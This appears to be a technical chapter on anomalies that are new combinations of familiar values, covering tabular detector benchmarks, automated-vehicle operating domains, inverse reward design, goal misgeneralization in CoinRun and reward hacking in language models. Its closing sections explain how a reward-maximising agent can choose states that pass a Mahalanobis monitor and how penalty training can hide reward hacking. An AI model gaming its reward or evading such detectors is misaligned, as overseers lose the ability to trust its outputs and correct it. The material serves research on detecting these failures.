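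*Investigating Mask-aware Prototype Learning for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2025) repeats the test on each anomaly type with a new neural network. It reports good results on all four types and a significant lead over the second-best method on dependency and clustered anomalies. A detector that is good at finding new combinations can therefore also do well on other anomalies, at least when its designers test it.

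*A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) puts equal numbers of all four anomaly types into each dataset to test how detectors handle them together rather than separately. CBLOF, the cluster-based detector, had an AUROC of 59, compared with an average of 73 on ADBench's 57 original datasets. A detector called Howso, apparently the paper's own, reached 91. The area under the precision–recall curve was much lower for both, at 14 for CBLOF and 33 for Howso, so even Howso ranked many ordinary states among its most suspicious. These scores combine all four types, so CBLOF's low AUROC can't be attributed to dependency anomalies in particular.

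*uLEAD-TabPFN* (2026) describes a detector that has also done well on ADBench's datasets. Much like FRaC, it looks for violations of the conditional relations between features. It uses a pretrained model for tabular data and accounts for the model's uncertainty about each relation. The paper reports the best average rank on datasets with a medium or large number of features, and competitive results overall. The case for per-feature detectors on real data rested largely on comparisons with older methods at default settings, so this result weakens it. An independent comparison would be more convincing because this one comes from the detector's own developers.

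Larger benchmarks may make such comparisons more reliable. *MacrOData* (2026) introduces a collection of 2,446 datasets in three parts:

| Part | Datasets | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| OddBench | 790 | Real cases that are anomalous because of what they mean |
| OvRBench | 856 | Real cases that are statistical outliers |
| SynBench | 800 | Synthetic cases of several types |

Each part has hundreds of datasets, so a difference of two or three points between detectors is less likely to depend on a single dataset such as *http*. The collection also has fixed training and test data, and its makers withhold the test labels for some datasets so that developers can't tune their detectors to them. Because the parts are separate, researchers can check whether a detector that does well on synthetic anomalies also does well on real ones, which a single average would hide.

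## Why are the operating limits of automated vehicles written attribute by attribute?

The range checks in earlier sections took their bounds from training data, but people write comparable limits for automated vehicles by hand. An *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a developer intends an automated driving system to work. It is usually written as a list of attributes, such as road type and rainfall, with the permitted values of each. A vehicle that checks only this list performs a range check, so it accepts every combination of permitted values, including untested ones.

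### Lists of roads, weather, light and traffic

The term "operational design domain" comes from SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the standard's definition, which covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

The British standards body BSI turned this into a detailed list in PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020). It sorts the attributes into scenery (such as road types, junctions and roadworks), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). Many attributes are divided into classes, such as rain, which ranges from light (below 2.5 mm an hour) to cloudburst (above 100 mm an hour).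 The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (ISO, 2023), keeps the same three groups.

One of Khastgir's examples is the domain for a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. One entry allows wind of up to 15 metres per second, and the next reads "For rainfall, we allow [up to 10 mm/h]". On the document's own scales, these limits are a near gale and heavy rain, so the domain includes both at once. Yet Khastgir also advises developers to consider combinations of weather attributes, such as a high rainfall rate with a strong breeze. The trial vehicle may have coped well with heavy rain in a near gale, but the list doesn't show whether anybody tested that combination.

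Short lists include even more combinations because, under ISO's rules, a developer who names a broad attribute accepts all its subdivisions. A developer who names a zone also accepts everything inside it that the definition doesn't explicitly exclude.

### Four permitted conditions at once

Suppose a company allows its automated vehicles to drive in rain, with low sun ahead, through roadworks and near cyclists, and makes 10,000 test drives. This example uses invented shares of drives with each condition and assumes that the conditions occur independently.

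| Conditions on the same drive | In the domain? | Share of drives | Expected test drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Yes | 10% | 1,000 |
| Low sun ahead | Yes | 5% | 500 |
| Roadworks | Yes | 4% | 400 |
| Cyclist | Yes | 20% | 2,000 |
| Rain and low sun | Yes | 0.5% | 50 |
| Rain, low sun and roadworks | Yes | 0.02% | 2 |
| All four | Yes | 0.004% | 0.4 |

The chance that no test drive includes all four is 67%. It would be higher in reality, because rain clouds usually hide the sun. Each condition can also make the others worse. Sunlight reflected from a wet road can hide temporary lane markings where roadworks force a cyclist into the vehicle's lane. If the shares are right, a fleet that makes 20,000 trips a day would meet the combination about four times in five days on average.

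Even a short list of attributes has too many combinations to test one by one. For six attributes, Khastgir's classes, with "none" or "dry" added where needed, give seven road types, eight surface conditions, six levels of rain, six kinds of light, five kinds of temporary structure and six kinds of vulnerable road user. The last column gives the smallest number of tests that could include every combination of a given size.

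| Attributes taken together | Combinations of values | Fewest possible tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 8 |
| 2 | 599 | 56 |
| 3 | 5,014 | 336 |
| 4 | 23,508 | 2,016 |
| All 6 | 60,480 | 60,480 |

Some of these combinations can't occur, such as a dry road in a cloudburst. But adding Khastgir's 13 classes of wind would raise the total to 786,240. At ten minutes each, 2,016 tests take two weeks of continuous driving, while 60,480 take 420 days. Testing every group of four is therefore realistic in a simulator, where engineers choose the weather. Those tests would include the combination of rain, sun, roadworks and cyclist. On public roads, engineers have to wait for that combination to happen.

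ISO requires a comparison of the test scenarios with the domain to analyse how much of the test space the scenarios cover. The t-way coverage described earlier would be one way to measure this. If each value is considered on its own, as few as eight drives could cover all the permitted values.

### What conditional statements can exclude

The standards do offer a way to exclude combinations of values that are each allowed separately. A *conditional statement* limits one attribute according to the value of another. Khastgir gives the example of a vehicle that may travel at 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. He warns that a table may not capture such dependencies. His sample checklist has only a "Yes" for motorways, but the version written in sentences adds an exception: "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]."

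Stating these dependencies was optional in the 2020 document. ISO then required the relationship between interdependent attributes to be defined in a prescribed format. PAS 1883 has since become a guide to applying the ISO standard, and BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) expands the grammar of definitions and adds examples.

A conditional statement can work very well when an engineer knows how the features are related. For the cautious robot, she could forbid above-average speeds whenever clearance is below −1. This excludes the fast-and-narrow state and raises a false alarm in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary moments.

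OpenODD is a format that lets computers process such statements. ASAM, an association of car makers, suppliers and research institutes, set out the requirements in a concept paper. In one example, a vehicle may drive at up to 80 km/h, but only up to 40 km/h in heavy fog. Another example combines two domains, one for highways in sunshine and one for urban roads in sunshine or rain. Merging their road types and weather conditions separately would permit highways in rain, which neither domain included, so the combined definition permits rain only on urban roads. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 in April 2025. It has modular rules for including and excluding conditions and can translate a definition between formats such as spreadsheets and YAML, a plain-text format for structured data.

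OpenODD's concept paper also distinguishes *permissive* definitions, which allow everything the author doesn't mention, from *restrictive* ones, which forbid it. A restrictive definition protects against a forgotten attribute, such as volcanic ash, but not against a forgotten combination. Once the author has allowed rain and low sun separately, only a further statement can exclude the two together.

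ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without any component failing, addresses the problem through *triggering conditions*, the specific conditions in a scenario that set off a hazardous reaction, such as glare that blinds a camera. A triggering condition can consist of several circumstances, so an analyst can record the combination of rain, low sun, roadworks and a cyclist even though each is permitted. Under the standard, developers also look for unknown hazardous scenarios and try to reduce their number. This goes further than a list of permitted values, but analysts still have to think of a combination or come across it in testing.

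### Who needs a readable list

Despite these gaps, there are strong practical reasons to use lists. AVSC, an industry consortium for automated vehicle safety, published a list of variables that manufacturers can use to explain an operating domain to public agencies and the general public. ISO requires a definition that the driver or dispatcher can understand. Someone deciding whether to switch the system on in fog needs an entry for fog.

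Lists also make two domains easy to compare. ASAM's concept paper sets a city's requirements against the abilities of a vehicle:

| Attribute | City | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | Up to high | Up to medium |
| Road users | All except lorries | All except cyclists |
| Weather | Sun, rain, fog, snow | Sun, rain |

Limits written attribute by attribute let anyone see why a vehicle isn't ready for a particular city, which no official could find out from a covariance matrix. A common format matters for the same reason. OpenODC's *Open Platform for Automated Driving Operational Design Conditions*, a project based on the Chinese national standard GB/T 45312—2025, says that each manufacturer declares its operating conditions in its own way, which prevents regulators and independent laboratories from comparing vehicles like for like. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International,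 Volkswagen's Andreas Richter called in 2026 for definitions that both humans and machines can read unambiguously.

A list is also easy to tighten. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* advises adding restrictions if a developer can't demonstrate sufficient safety within the defined conditions. But restricting a single attribute can exclude many more drives than necessary. In the invented example, banning rain would remove the untested combination, which occurs on 0.004% of drives, but it would keep the vehicle off the road for 10% of them. A conditional statement would exclude far fewer drives, but only if somebody had noticed the problem.

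### Rare surprises and two crashes

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that noticing such problems one by one may not be enough. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), he considers a developer who tests a vehicle on public roads and fixes each surprise as it appears. This works if a few kinds of surprise account for most of the danger, but if the danger comes from a very large number of extremely rare kinds, the developer can keep fixing them without making the vehicle much safer.

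Suppose a vehicle meets one surprise per million miles and its developer tests it for 100 million miles. If there were ten equally common kinds of surprise, the developer would almost certainly see all of them. With 100,000 equally common kinds, the developer would see about 100, and fixing those would remove only 0.1% of future surprises. Koopman's argument covers every sort of surprise, but it fits unseen combinations well because a few familiar conditions can combine in a great many ways. How much of the real danger these combinations account for is an open question.

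Koopman considers lists useful. He and Frank Fratrik published long lists of factors in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019) to help developers make their requirements and test plans more complete.

The best-documented crash involving a dangerous combination of familiar conditions happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A test vehicle running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The weather was clear, and the road was dry and lit by street lights. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It never identified her as a pedestrian, because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and Uber's design did not account for jaywalking.

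A pedestrian, a bicycle, darkness and a stretch of road without a crosswalk are all ordinary, and a range check on each would have raised no alarm. One can infer from the NTSB's findings that the system failed on their combination, but the NTSB did not draw that conclusion. It named the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety management. The strongest support for the inference is that the system could recognise pedestrians in one context but not in another.

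In an earlier crash, by contrast, a limit on road type alone would have been enough if the car had enforced it. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver assistance system, hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla had designed the system for limited-access highways, but drivers could use it elsewhere, including on this road, which had cross traffic. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

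### The UN regulation and national rules

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them, Regulation 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the markets that endorsed it.

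According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a parallel proposal for a Global Technical Regulation would require manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and write a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system can drive safely. They would also have to keep monitoring the vehicles after release. Monitoring helps catch rare combinations because a large fleet can encounter some within days that a test programme may never include.

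A safety case can include evidence about combinations, but its value depends on how much evidence the authorities demand. Guidance on this was still in draft in spring 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes the guidance as an aid to interpreting the requirements and judging the evidence the same way everywhere, with a restructured version due that September.

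National rules also rely on stated conditions. China's GB/T 45312—2025 covers *operational design conditions*, ISO's term for an operational design domain that also includes the vehicle's internal state. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, whether a vehicle counts as self-driving depends on the locations and circumstances in which it is meant to drive itself.

### Checking the domain while driving

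A vehicle also has to detect when it is about to leave its domain. ISO calls the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment the *current operational domain*, and expects the system to compare them with the domain's definition as it drives. If the vehicle is about to leave the domain, it can prompt a person to take over, continue with reduced abilities, or stop safely. The definition can include time limits, such as at most two minutes of heavy rain.

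Even a single attribute can be hard to check. Khastgir points out that rainfall varies within seconds and over tens of metres, so the rain at the vehicle may be much heavier than the reported average. A limit of 10 mm an hour therefore means little unless the definition also states the period and area over which to measure the rain.

Combinations are easy to check once they are in the definition. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, argues that ambiguous terms in earlier definitions led to misunderstandings, and proposes a formal definition. Software can translate a formal definition into logic and test the current conditions against every range and conditional statement. OpenODD likewise requires a clear yes or no for every situation. In the rain, with low sun, roadworks and a cyclist, the answer would still be yes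 unless the developer had written a statement about that combination. The check shows that the vehicle is inside its domain, but not that anyone has tested those conditions.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for somewhat more in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It asks developers to describe the distribution of each operating parameter as well as its range, and to consider dependencies between parameters, so that the permitted range of one can depend on the value of another. The distributions would show that low sun is rarer than rain, but one distribution per parameter can't show how often the two occur together.

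## What does an unseen combination do to an agent's reward?

Keeping an agent within permitted conditions is useful only if its reward is accurate there. A reward that was accurate throughout training can be wrong for a new combination of familiar values, because the training data never separated the effects of features that rose and fell together.

### Rewards that agree in training

Suppose the robot's reward is a weighted sum of its speed and clearance. The table compares three possible choices of weights.

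| Weight on speed | Weight on clearance | Reward, fast-and-wide | Reward, fast-and-narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | −3 |

During training, the first two rewards differ by speed minus clearance, which has a standard deviation of only 0.45. In the fast-and-narrow state, they differ by 3.

Now suppose the designers estimate the weights from ratings of 100 training states, each with a random error of standard deviation 1. Apart from the ratings, they know only that the average state has a reward of 0. The variance of the estimated reward in a new state is then about D²/100, where D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The variance is 0.024 in the fast-and-wide state (a standard deviation of 0.15) and 0.45 in the fast-and-narrow one (a standard deviation of 0.67). A hundred ratings would usually be enough to tell the three rewards in the table apart,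 but ten would not, because the standard deviation in the fast-and-narrow state would then be 2.1.

The uncertainty grows quickly as the correlation approaches 1:

| Correlation of speed and clearance | Standard deviation, fast-and-wide | Standard deviation, fast-and-narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.15 | 2.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.15 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 0.15 | Unlimited |

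At a correlation of 0.9, the designers would need 1,900 ratings of ordinary states to know the fast-and-narrow reward as precisely as they now know the fast-and-wide one. Rating a fast-and-narrow state directly gives as much information about that reward as 45 ratings of ordinary states, where 45 is the combination's D².

An agent that picks the state with the highest estimated reward makes the problem worse, because it tends to pick states whose reward it overestimates. Suppose the two example states have the same true reward. The agent would choose each half the time, and it would overestimate the reward by 0.03 on average when it chose fast-and-wide and by 0.52 when it chose fast-and-narrow.

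### When a new combination does no harm

If the reward is a sum of separate effects and the designers know each one, a new combination causes no special difficulty. Suppose they rate 50 states where only speed varies and 50 where only clearance varies, with the other feature held at its average. The estimated reward then has a standard deviation of 0.3 in both example states, even though the designers never rated either combination.

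Both conditions are necessary. In the first table, every reward is a sum of separate effects, but the size of each effect can't be determined from ordinary driving. If the effects interact, measuring them separately is not enough. For example, high speed may be harmless in a wide passage but dangerous in a narrow one, and a sum of separate effects can't represent that difference.

Ordinary driving can also hide an interaction. In training, the product of speed and clearance correlates at 0.95 with the square of speed, so rewards based on either term look much alike. Both terms equal 2.25 in the fast-and-wide state, but in the fast-and-narrow state the square is still 2.25 while the product is −2.25. The variance formula doesn't reflect this difference because it assumes a linear reward.

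### Treating a designed reward as evidence

Designers often write a reward by hand instead of fitting it to ratings. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that an agent should not take such a reward literally. A designer chooses it because it produces good behaviour in the situations she has in mind, so it is evidence of what she wants in those situations. If w* stands for the weights she really wants, the probability that she writes the weights w is proportional to

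exp(β × average reward, according to w*, of the behaviour that w produces in training),

where β is larger for designers who are better at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule reverses this and gives the probability of each possible w*, given the weights she wrote. Rewards that would lead to the same behaviour in training come out about equally probable.

Suppose the designer wrote the weights (2, 0) for a building with only slow-and-narrow and fast-and-wide states. All three rewards in the first table would produce the same behaviour there. A robot that took (2, 0) literally would have no preference between the two example states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the agent draw several rewards from the probable ones and plan for the worst of them. The worst case is 3 in the fast-and-wide state and −3 in the fast-and-narrow one, so the robot would avoid the new combination.

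They tested the method in Lavaland, a grid where a simulated robot has to reach a target. The training map contains dirt and grass, while 5% of the test map is lava, which the designer forgot to penalise. In one condition, lava has its own indicator, which was off throughout training. This novelty is marginal, so a range check on the indicator would catch it.

The reward-hacking condition tests an unseen combination of familiar sensor readings. Two sensors each report whether a cell is dirt, grass or target, and they always agree in training. At test time, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. Each reading is familiar on its own, so a range check would pass the cell. The designer's reward may rely on the sensor that reports a target, but a reward with the same weights on the other sensor would have worked equally well in training. The cautious robot therefore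 heads for a cell that both sensors report as a target. In both conditions, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally.

In a harder version, the robot received 50 numerical features whose distribution depended on the terrain, with no indicator for any terrain type. The cautious robot still avoided lava when the designed reward was a linear function of those features. Both it and the literal robot did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target and the designer based the reward on those labels. For the literal robot, the problem was that the classifier had a good chance of labelling at least one lava cell as a target. The labels are also not a linear function of the features, so the cautious robot had to find linear rewards that matched the designed behaviour as well as work out how uncertain those rewards were.

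Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold on unfamiliar terrain. And the method can't be expected to work unless one of its candidate rewards is close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used only linear rewards, which could not represent an interaction between speed and clearance.

They suggest asking the designer about uncertain cases. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, developed this idea on maps of 12 × 12 cells. Each query offers several candidate rewards, and a person chooses the one that leads to the best behaviour on a given map. An earlier method used a single map for all its queries. It came close to the best behaviour after about 50 answers but never identified the exact reward. Liampas repeated each query for every map in a batch and needed between 10 and 30 answers to find the exact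 reward. A reward can have different consequences on different maps, so using several maps can distinguish candidates that a single map can't.

Liampas also added new features with each batch, and the method then needed about 40 answers. These features had been zero on all earlier maps, so the test involved new values of individual features at least as much as new combinations. The answers came from a program that knew the true reward, and a real person would find the questions harder. The cautious planner sometimes stayed near its starting point instead of heading for the goal.

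### Familiar states, familiar actions and unfamiliar pairs

An agent can produce a new combination in a familiar state by taking an action it has never tried there. For the robot, a narrow passage is a familiar state and driving fast is a familiar action, but it has never driven fast through a narrow passage.

Unseen combinations of states and actions are a central problem in *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent only on recorded data. Many methods estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. That "best" action may be one that nobody recorded in that state, so its estimated value is pure extrapolation. If the agent overestimates the value by 0.5 at every step and discounts future rewards by 1% per step, the total error grows to about 50. The agent can't discover the mistake during training because it can't try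 the action and see what reward follows.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup demonstrated the effect in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019). They trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same data from a simulated one-legged robot. The agent whose own actions had produced the data did much better than the one that only learned from the recording. To fix this, they used a model that proposes actions similar to those recorded in similar states, and the agent chooses the proposed action with the highest estimated value. This restricts the combination of state and action, which a range check on the action would not do.

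Another remedy is to subtract a penalty for new pairs. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues studied one such penalty in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023). One network with fixed random weights turns each state–action pair into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers for the recorded pairs. A large prediction error suggests that the pair is new. Nikulin and colleagues found that this error could distinguish new actions well enough, contrary to what earlier researchers had concluded. However, the agent had difficulty reducing the penalty when the random network received the state and the action side by side. The method worked much better when one input scaled and shifted the network's internal response to the other. A penalty therefore has to guide the agent back to familiar pairs as well as detect new ones.

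### A coin that was always at the end of the level

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

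The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are like two features with a correlation of 1. Every training level rewards both equally, so more levels of the same kind can't separate them. Which goal the agent learns depends on which is easier to learn with its network and training method.

Whether a range check would catch the moved coin depends on which features it checks. If one feature is the coin's position in the level, a coin in the middle is out of range. If the features are whether a coin is nearby and how far the agent is from the end, both values are familiar and only the combination is new.

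Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels gave the agent a few examples of the missing combination and greatly improved its pursuit of the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Similarly, with a correlation of 1, the variance of the robot's reward in the fast-and-narrow state is unlimited after 100 ordinary ratings, but it falls to 0.5 if two of the 100 ratings are of that state.

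Some tasks are harder. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

A simple score can hide this kind of failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent collected randomly placed coins in 59% of levels. But a baseline agent collected them in 55.5%, because many coins lie on the way to the end. The standard agent didn't seek out the coin and ran past it.

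The agent's estimate of future reward gave no better warning. Langosco and colleagues examined the *critic*, the part of the agent that makes this estimate, on 950 images. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was present made no clear difference. The critic had also not learned the same goal as the part that chooses actions. Its estimate was highest just before the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it.

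*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term *distinguishing levels* for levels on which the true goal and the substitute require different behaviour. It proposes training agents to minimise their largest shortfall from the best possible result, an objective called minimax regret, instead of maximising their average reward. If one level in a thousand is distinguishing, an agent that pursues the substitute loses at most 0.1% of its average reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it, but its largest shortfall is the whole reward of that level. The paper also checks that agents with low scores had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn the game. In two maze tasks, all the agents did well on ordinary levels, and those that missed the true goal on distinguishing levels still pursued the substitute competently. Minimax regret needs at least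 some distinguishing levels in training, so it can't make up for a combination that the training levels never contain.

### Detectors for agents

If an agent could detect unfamiliar states, it could slow down or ask for help before relying on its reward. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the Mahalanobis distance on agents trained to play six Atari games. They took the features from the last hidden layer of the agent's network and reduced them to 50 principal components. For each action, they estimated a mean and covariance matrix from the states in which the agent chose it. They scored each new state by its D² from the closest mean and set a limit meant to pass 95% of ordinary states.

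Half the test states were ordinary, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The others contained random noise or small changes designed to mislead the agent, or came from a different game. The table shows accuracy in per cent on some of these tests. The first detector scales each feature separately and ignores correlations. The robust one estimates the covariance from the most tightly clustered majority of training states.

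| Game | Unusual states | Separate features | Mahalanobis | Robust Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Random noise | 60 | 63 | 89 |
| Breakout | Misleading changes | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| Breakout | Screens from Asterix | 50 | 50 | 91 |
| Enduro | Screens from Fishing Derby | 50 | 78 | 96 |
| Asterix | Screens from Space Invaders | 49 | 49 | 46 |
| Fishing Derby | Screens from Tutankham | 50 | 50 | 62 |

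The plain Mahalanobis distance was often no better than checking the features separately, and both methods failed to detect many screens from entirely different games. This may be because principal components are uncorrelated over the training data as a whole, so scaling them separately already accounts for much of the original correlation.

Robust estimation made a much larger difference, although the training data in these tests contained no contaminated states. Part of the improvement may come from a stricter limit. On Enduro, its accuracy was 95.9% in five of six tests. A detector that caught every unusual state and falsely flagged 8% of ordinary ones would have the same accuracy. Accuracy at a single limit can't show whether the robust distance also ranks states better.

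Zhang and colleagues also ran the detectors while the agents were still learning. In those tests, using the full covariance matrix had no consistent advantage over treating features separately, perhaps because the features kept changing and the estimates were noisy. None of the tests rearranged familiar objects within one game, as moving the coin in CoinRun does, so they provide little evidence about new combinations in particular.

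### Reward hacking as an outlier

Developers of language models often train a *reward model* to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This can lead to *reward hacking*, in which responses score well without being better, for example because they are long or overly cautious. Features such as length and helpfulness may be correlated in the responses people compared, but training for a high score may then produce long responses that aren't helpful.

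*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of features. Its training favours features that help predict people's preferences and penalises other information. Miao and colleagues then measure the Mahalanobis distance between a new response and the responses the language model gave before training on the reward.

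They tested four language models with seven or eight billion parameters on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked if they were overcautious, off target, or wordy and repetitive. The hacked responses consistently had much larger distances than the normal ones. Straight-line distance and the angle between feature vectors separated the two groups poorly. That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of accounting for correlations, because straight-line distance also ignores differences in the features' variances.

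As a warning sign, Miao and colleagues track the share of responses whose distance is so large that it would occur less than 1% of the time if the features followed a bell curve. With a standard reward model, this share was low at first and rose sharply later in training. As a remedy, they lower the reward by a multiple of the distance. The table shows results for Llama 2, one of the four models. GPT-4 compared its responses after training with this penalty to its responses after training with each of two alternatives, all using InfoRM.

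| Prompts | Alternative | Penalty better | Tie | Penalty worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing helpfulness | No penalty | 28% | 48% | 24% |
| Testing harmlessness | No penalty | 39% | 45% | 16% |
| Testing helpfulness | Usual penalty on word probabilities | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| Testing harmlessness | Usual penalty on word probabilities | 30% | 46% | 24% |

The distance penalty therefore helped most on the harmlessness prompts, where hacking had remained a problem. On the helpfulness prompts, it restricted the model less than the usual penalty did.

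The method depends on InfoRM's features. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a standard reward model did not reliably indicate hacking. The labels are also limited because GPT-4 assigned them using known patterns of hacking, so it could have labeled a new kind as normal.

### When an agent searches for states that pass

Most detector tests use novel states that researchers chose without regard to the detector. An agent that maximises its reward will choose states that are harder for the detector. If the detector blocks some of the states with overestimated rewards, the agent will move to the best-scoring states that remain, and some of these may be states the detector should have blocked.

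Suppose designers rate 1,000 states with 50 features, and the agent may enter any state with a D² up to 76, a limit that 99% of ordinary states fall within. The estimated reward in any particular accepted state has a standard deviation of at most 0.28. But if all states were equally good, the accepted state with the highest estimated reward would appear about 2 better than average. With 50 features, the agent has many directions to search, and it finds the one in which the errors add up.

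The agent can also exploit how a detector combines evidence from its features. For the robot with 98 extra features, the fast-and-narrow state usually raises an alarm. But if the robot can keep all 98 at their averages, D² is only 45, far below the limit of 136, so the state always passes. The robot could even reach a speed of +2.6 with a clearance of −2.6 without an alarm, and a range check with bounds at ±3.2 would accept that state too. Adding a minimum for D² would not stop a robot that let the other features vary just enough to exceed it.

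If training rewards high scores and penalises alarms, it favours any behaviour that scores high without raising an alarm, whether or not the agent intends this. The same applies to InfoRM's penalty, which trains the language model to produce responses with small distances. Small distances after such training are therefore weak evidence that the hacking has stopped. GPT-4's separate judgements are better evidence, but only for the kinds of hacking it can detect.
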